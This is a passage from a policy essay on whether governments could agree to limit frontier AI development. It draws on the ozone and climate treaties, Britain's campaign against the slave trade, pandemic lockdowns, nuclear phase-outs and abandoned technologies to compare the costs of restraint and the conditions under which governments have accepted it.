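Governments could pay in kind instead of cash. Letting another country use an existing model costs far less than training a new one. Governments could also offer access to chips. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests that the two countries could govern computing power jointly and on equal terms, replacing the controls that the United States now imposes alone. For China, an end to those controls could be worth far more than any sum Congress would approve. The American government would have to give up some of its lead, which may be harder for it than spending money.

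### Terms that last

States also bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for a long time, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Scholars had mostly seen a long future as good for cooperation, since a country that expects to deal with its partners for decades has more to lose by cheating. Fearon pointed out that a long future also gives each side more reason to hold out for a better deal before signing.

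Suppose an agreement is worth a combined $10 billion a year to two countries, and the one with the better terms gets $6 billion of it. A country that refuses the worse terms for a year loses $4 billion. If the agreement will last two years, the better terms are worth an extra $4 billion, so holding out breaks even only if the other side is certain to give in. If the agreement will last 20 years, the better terms are worth an extra $40 billion, and holding out pays if the other side has more than a one-in-ten chance of giving in. When both sides reason like this, they can go years without an agreement.

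Multiplying all the payoffs changes nothing here either, so Fearon's argument is more about how long an agreement's effects last than how large they are. Lasting effects are likely to make agreement on AI harder. A government may fear that accepting a limit while its companies are behind will keep them behind for good, and the leading country may fear that the same limit will give its rival time to catch up.

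The Protocol's negotiators eased this problem by settling the terms in stages. The 1987 text provided for regular reviews, and members had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times by 1998, so nobody had to agree to a complete phase-out at the start. But the cuts themselves were permanent. Barrett counts this as a strength because companies don't redesign their products for a rule that may soon disappear.

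For AI, the corresponding question is how a country can leave an agreement. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

Finke proposes a limit that runs for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. A member could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. If a country outside the treaty suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, it would need at least about four months to build a frontier data centre, and members would want to be free to respond by then. This notice period is shorter than is usual in other treaties, and a third of the 12 months in MIRI's draft.

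An easy exit should make signing less frightening, and it reduces the advantage of holding out for perfect terms. But it also makes the limit less reliable. If AI companies expect the limit to lapse, they will use the time to prepare for a fast restart, as Finke recognises. Some tension of this kind seems unavoidable, because being hard to leave is what makes a commitment useful to the other side.

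### Agreeing before anyone has to stop

A conditional treaty is another way to reduce what states give up by signing. Members agree to stop only if certain warning signs appear. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a version in which developers could train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if it judged the risk unacceptable.

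A pause that takes effect only if warning signs appear could help governments that disagree about the danger reach an agreement. Suppose an immediate pause would cost a country $500 billion. If its government thinks there is a 2% chance that the warning signs will ever appear, a conditional pause has an expected cost of $10 billion, and the government might agree to it in return for a modest concession. A government that puts the chance at 30% would also sign, because it expects the protection to matter.

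If the warning signs do appear later, the sceptical country faces the full $500 billion cost and has every reason to dispute the evidence. The tests are not good enough to settle that dispute. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI institute as saying that evaluations could not certify a system as safe, and add that a model that shows a dangerous ability in a test isn't necessarily dangerous in practice. China was also outside the network of institutes when the proposal for a treaty through trade talks appeared, and it would be unlikely to accept a verdict from a body it didn't belong to.

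Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that shared warning signs combined with enforceable brakes could work without trust between the two governments. That requires brakes that work even when one side most wants to ignore them. A physical safeguard, such as joint control over the data centres, would be more convincing than a signed agreement.

### Doesn't a bigger prize leave more to share?

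An optimist might say that AI's value should make agreement easier, because if it could add trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, there should be enough to give every country a good deal.

The surplus from a limit on AI is the harm it prevents minus the benefit it forgoes. Making AI more valuable raises the forgone benefit, so unless the danger rises too, states have less to share. The argument that larger stakes give states more to share is stronger for agreements that let AI development continue in a safer form. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would allow only a joint international laboratory to build the most capable models. If that worked, the members would have a very large benefit to divide.

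States would then have to believe that they would get their share. Suppose the United States offers China 30% of a future gain of $10 trillion, or $3 trillion, in return for slowing down now. Once the United States has the technology and China has fallen behind, nothing forces the United States to pay. If China thinks there is a 20% chance that a future president will keep the promise, the offer is worth $600 billion to China. A larger prize makes the offer more generous, but it also makes the promise more tempting to break. The technology's military value makes the problem worse, since a state that fears being coerced by a stronger rival can't count on any share of the money.

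The Protocol largely avoided this trap. The Fund paid for one project at a time, and a developing country that stopped receiving money could stop cutting its use of CFCs. Parties to an AI agreement could also trade in stages, such as a shipment of chips for a round of inspections. A joint laboratory could give each member a copy of every model it finished, so that no member had to wait until the end for the benefits. But copies are hard to take back, and a member could leave with the latest model and improve it alone.

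### Who was asking for an agreement in 2026?

Governments' positions on AI at the United Nations in September 2026 roughly matched what they had at stake. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump, whose country has the most valuable AI companies, rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

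The match between economic stakes and positions isn't perfect. French president Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls even though France is home to Mistral. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. That falls well short of a limit, but it goes further than their own government wanted. Finland and Norway would give up little by supporting restraint, so their declaration is weak evidence of what the United States or China would accept.

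Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, thinks the United States and China are the countries that matter. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026), he proposes a technological disarmament pact between them. He draws on the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two simultaneous races, one between a few companies and one between the two powers. Ferguson argues that Washington leaves its companies alone largely because it fears losing to China, so controlling the race between companies requires an agreement on the race between the countries. Wolf thinks such a pact would make everyone feel safer, but he expects that attempts to regulate AI will most likely fail.

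In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) are also doubtful about a slowdown and say neither country is ready for one, but they think the two still have plenty to discuss. Those discussions may help them agree on limits later. In 1985 governments could not agree to restrict CFCs, so they signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research and exchanging information. The convention also gave them a process for negotiating a protocol, which they agreed on in 1987.

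## Have governments restrained things of great economic value before?

Governments have sometimes given up far more than the CFC phase-out cost. Britain spent 60 years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, which may have cost it nearly 2% of its national income a year. In 2020 most governments closed large parts of their economies. They have done much less about fossil fuels, the most valuable products that any treaty has tried to limit. A fair test should choose cases by how much was at stake, regardless of what governments did, so it should start with fossil fuels.

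### Fossil fuels and the two protocols

The world burns a little over 100 million barrels of oil a day. At $70 a barrel, that is about $2.6 trillion a year, or more than 2% of world output, before counting coal and gas. CFC sales were about 0.015% of world output, and Nvidia's are now about 0.4%.

In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone, but in 1997 it voted unanimously against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries. Later that year, in the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries promised that their greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 would be about 5% below the 1990 level. President Clinton signed the Protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

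Sunstein attributes the difference to what each treaty offered the United States. The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.

| For the United States | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit of the treaty | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if it acted alone | $1,373 billion | About zero |

On these figures, Kyoto's low benefit was a bigger obstacle than its high cost. After adjusting for inflation, it would have cost about 13 times as much as the first version of the Montreal Protocol, which fits the idea that expensive limits fail. But its benefit was more than 300 times smaller. If Kyoto had offered Americans the same benefit as the Montreal Protocol, that benefit would have been 13 times its cost.

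Kyoto's yearly cost was also fairly modest. The $325 billion is the present value of costs spread over many decades. At an interest rate of 4%, that is equivalent to paying $13 billion a year forever, or about 0.2% of American output in 1990.

However, Kyoto's benefit was low partly because fossil fuels were so valuable. China and India would not accept limits that might slow their growth, and rich countries would not promise deep cuts. Sunstein's Kyoto figures came from a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Economic weight can therefore weaken a treaty during negotiations, which makes its benefits look too small to justify its costs.

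All of these numbers are disputable. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost ran from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. The Clinton administration expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought that total benefits should exceed costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible, but Sunstein's worldwide figures are $96 billion in benefits and at least $217 billion in costs. Sunstein adds that American officials acted on what they believed at the time, and that his comparison covers only two treaties.

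### Was the problem cost or enforcement?

Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. He argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, make them keep their promises, and require large cuts, all at once. Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out and faced no penalty. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. Russia only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen 30% by 1997 because its economy had shrunk.

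In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions and good enforcement. Even the United States has given in to a credible threat. It imposed tariffs on foreign steel in 2002 and kept them after losing the case at the World Trade Organization. The European Union then prepared tariffs on goods from politically sensitive states, including citrus fruit from Florida. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

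Sunstein's account fits the United States better, since it had so much to gain from protecting ozone that it needed no threats, while Barrett's better fits countries that had less to gain. For fossil fuels, economic weight also makes enforcement harder. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but almost every product takes energy to make, and making two identical products in the same country can cause very different emissions. The EU still began applying a carbon charge to imports of a few goods, including steel and cement, in January 2026.

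Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a later addition to the Montreal Protocol, countries are cutting back HFCs, the CFC substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In December 2020, less than two months after taking the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, President Trump signed a law to phase down HFCs. More than 20 Republican senators voted to ratify the amendment in 2022. American companies had replacements to sell, and the amendment will eventually ban trade in HFCs with countries that stay out. Both the low cost of limiting HFCs and the threat to trade could explain why the United States accepted these limits but refused limits on another cause of warming. This case alone can't separate the two explanations.

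### What has happened since Kyoto?

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each set its own target, with no penalty for missing it. These terms also made it easy to leave. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 75% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

Europe has gone further. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a legally binding target of cutting emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040, though up to five percentage points can come from paying for cuts abroad.

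Giving up fossil fuels has also become much less expensive. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar farms cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. Governments helped lower this cost mainly by subsidising solar power, particularly in Germany and China, rather than by capping fossil fuels. But renewable energy has so far mostly met new demand without reducing the use of oil and gas. Even when a cheap substitute exists, governments have to limit the old product if they want people to stop using it quickly.

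Fossil fuels are the best evidence that economic weight prevents restraint. Governments have known about the danger for decades, but most have avoided binding limits that would slow growth.

### Britain and the slave trade

In the early 1800s Britain had more to lose from ending the slave trade than any other country. Its ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Its colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, and the West Indian crop was worth about 4% of national income.

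Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Britain also spent decades pressing other countries to stop, using treaties, bribes and naval patrols. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that these efforts cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that it lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

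The historian Alan Lester objects to how people use this estimate. Campaigners for a monument to the navy's West Africa Squadron have claimed that the squadron alone cost 2% of national income. In Kaufmann and Pape's figures, ships, diplomacy and courts together cost only 0.05%. Compensation to slave owners was 0.09%, and most of the rest was trade that Britain gave up. The individual items actually add up to 1.95%, so the total is approximate.

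A comparison with AI should include forgone trade, but lost exports are not the same as lost income. If a Manchester merchant sold cloth in India instead of Jamaica, Britain lost only the difference in profit. The forgone benefit was therefore probably well below 1.78%. Even a third of that figure would be about 20 times the share of world output that the CFC phase-out was expected to cost.

The losses fell on merchants, shipowners, taxpayers and anyone who bought sugar. The slave owners were a small group with a lot at stake. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) notes that the government bought off their opposition with £20 million, about 5% of a year's national output. The enslaved people got nothing. A payment equal to the same share of output in the United States today would be about $1.6 trillion, less than a third of Nvidia's market value.

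Britain also accepted that its rivals would gain. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. People who oppose a national limit on AI fear the same kind of loss. But sugar gave Britain's rivals little military advantage, while more advanced AI might give a rival a large one.

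Two explanations of why Britain persisted fit together reasonably well. Kaufmann and Pape emphasise party politics. The abolitionists were mostly middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption in English life. The main parties were so evenly matched that neither could risk losing these voters. Marginal Revolution describes newer research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, which found that moral conviction mattered most in Parliament's votes on ending the patrols. Conviction could explain how individual members voted, while the close contest between parties explains why governments listened to abolitionists.

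After 1835 the abolitionists lost one major fight. In 1846 Parliament began lowering the extra tax on foreign sugar, much of which slaves had grown. This time the public had mobilised against them, because it wanted cheaper sugar.

Scholars also disagree about how much Britain achieved. Kaufmann and Pape credit its efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. Lester quotes the historian David Eltis, who thinks the navy itself did very little. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) argues that politics in Brazil, the largest remaining buyer, mattered as much as British force. Brazil outlawed the trade in 1831, but the law had no effect and the trade grew. It enforced a new law after 1850, when its government was stronger and its leaders had changed their minds, though British warships were also seizing slave ships in its waters.

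### The Covid-19 lockdowns

The lockdowns of 2020 were the largest deliberate restriction of economic activity in recent history. In January 2020 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year, but it shrank by about 3%, a difference of roughly six percentage points. In Britain, output in April 2020 was about a quarter lower than in February.

Much of this would have happened without any law, because people were afraid of the virus. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone location data to compare visits to American businesses on either side of county and state borders where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of that. *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen et al., 2020) found something similar in Scandinavia. Spending fell by 29% in Denmark, which closed much of its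 economy, and by 25% in Sweden, which mostly didn't.

If legal restrictions caused an eighth of the world's loss, they cost a little under 1% of a year's output. That is a rough guess, and probably too low for countries with strict lockdowns, such as Britain and Italy. Comparing neighbours also misses any effect one government's lockdown had on people elsewhere, who may have stayed at home because of it.

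Restaurants, hotels and their low-paid staff lost the most from Covid lockdowns, and governments compensated many of them. Britain paid up to 80% of the wages of employees who couldn't work. Most national lockdowns lasted only weeks or a few months at a time, and American output was back to its pre-pandemic level by early 2021. China kept its strict controls until December 2022, then dropped them after protests and a sharp economic slowdown.

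The lockdowns show that governments will quickly accept a large loss if the danger is obvious and they expect the measure to end. They are weaker evidence about a cap on AI training that might last for decades. Within weeks, the lockdowns also protected the people who bore the loss.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

It may be easier to stop a technology before it has many users and owners. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s. In 1978 voters rejected opening it by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it has never produced nuclear power. Austria gave up little, because it had plenty of hydroelectric power.

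Germany gave up more when it phased out nuclear power, which supplied 22% of its electricity in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once, and the last three shut in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or 0.1% to 0.3% of German output. Most of this was the harm from air pollution, since coal replaced much of the lost power. The people who breathed the pollution could not easily connect it to the reactor closures, which probably made the policy easier to keep. The power companies noticed their losses immediately, and the government eventually paid them €2.4 billion.

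Where nuclear power supplied more of the electricity, governments have tended to reverse decisions to phase it out. Swedes voted in 1980 for a phase-out, but nuclear power went on supplying around 40% of their electricity, and parliament dropped the plan in 2010. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. Lithuania is an exception. It closed a plant that produced about 70% of its electricity because the EU had made closure a condition of membership, which Lithuania valued more than the plant.

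Restricting genetically modified crops cost the EU less than it seemed to. The EU stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s, when many consumers distrusted them. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow only one type, a maize that resists insects, and many countries don't allow it. Park and colleagues (2011) estimated in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* that farmers were losing €443 million to €929 million a year, which is less than 0.01% of the EU's output. The loss was small partly because Europe restricted growing these crops much more than using them. It feeds its animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soy products a year, mostly from modified crops.

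A limit that applies in only one place can therefore cost little, because other places still supply the benefit. European countries could similarly ban frontier AI development and buy AI services from American companies, but if the whole world banned it, there would be no outside supplier.

### What about the technologies nobody built?

Researchers have collected many more cases of technological restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, describes some of them, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a nuclear bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Most of the 31 to 38 national programmes to build or consider nuclear weapons also ended without a bomb. Maas has counted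 about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they didn't. That is plausible, but most of these cases are weak evidence that governments will restrain something of great economic value. A giant bomb or radioactive dust had little commercial value. The Soviet computer network might have been very valuable, but Maas doesn't suggest that officials cancelled it because it was dangerous.

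It is also hard to tell whether people held back a good technology or abandoned a bad one. Maas lists electric cars, which were about as common as petrol cars in the United States around 1900. He attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. One objection is that batteries of the time could not match a tank of petrol, in which case buyers gave up very little by switching. When people drop a technology early, they stop improving it, so the benefit they gave up is often impossible to measure.

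AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases where someone gave up a technology from which they could have expected substantial value because of harm that would have fallen mainly on others. Britain's withdrawal from the slave trade clearly passes, but the American decision on CFCs doesn't, because Americans expected to get skin cancer themselves. AI is somewhere in between, since an AI catastrophe could kill the people who built the system along with everyone else. In that respect, restraint over AI should be easier than in the cases AI Impacts is looking for.

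According to Maas, technologies that one country or company gave up often needed years of work before they earned anything, belonged to a single institution, or met strong public dislike. He thought in 2022 that these conditions were weaker or missing for AI. The first is even weaker now that AI developers earn billions of dollars while still developing the technology, but public dislike of AI has grown a great deal, at least in the United States.

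### What did the costly restraints have in common?

The table compares the cases on roughly the same scale. The costs are approximate, and the Kyoto figure is a forecast for a treaty that the United States never joined.

| Case | Cost per year, as a share of output | Who lost most | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, United States | 0.2% | Energy users and producers | Never started |
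| Slave trade, Britain | Up to 1.8% | Merchants, sugar buyers, taxpayers | 60 years, then permanent |
| Covid-19 restrictions, world | Perhaps 1%, for one year | Service businesses and their staff | Weeks or months at a time |
| Nuclear phase-out, Germany | 0.1% to 0.3% | People exposed to coal pollution | Permanent so far |
| Modified crops, EU | Under 0.01% | Farmers | Since the late 1990s |

Cost alone doesn't explain which limits governments accepted. The United States refused the Kyoto Protocol, which would probably have cost it 0.2% a year, while Britain kept up a limit for decades that may have cost several times more.

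In the two most expensive restraints, the public could see the harm. Covid-19 filled hospitals within weeks. Most people in Britain did not see the slave trade themselves, so abolitionists showed them by publishing diagrams of how captains packed captives into their ships. Many people also changed their behaviour before the law required it. One campaigner estimated that 300,000 people in Britain gave up slave-grown sugar in the early 1790s, much as Americans later stopped buying CFC spray cans. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but AI companies' sales keep rising steeply.

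Britain also had the world's strongest navy and a domestic movement that neither party could ignore. Lockdowns did not depend on a dominant country, because each government could protect its own people to some extent without waiting for others. Lockdowns were also temporary, unlike the end of the slave trade. In both cases, governments paid some of the people who stood to lose most.

These similarities are suggestive, but other cases might not share them. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, although taxes on it had supplied around a third of federal revenue before the income tax. The ban was repealed even though a powerful movement had backed it.

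These cases are also too few to give a probability that governments will limit AI. Three of them involved activities worth more than about 1% of output: fossil fuels, the slave trade and ordinary life during the pandemic. Governments imposed strong limits in two of the three. Even if these three were a random sample, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of strong limits would run from 9% to 99%. They aren't random, because historians write about abolition but seldom about limits that nobody proposed. *No True Scotland* argues for also counting evidence from premodern and obscure societies. That would lengthen the list, but it wouldn't show how many valuable things governments never considered restraining.
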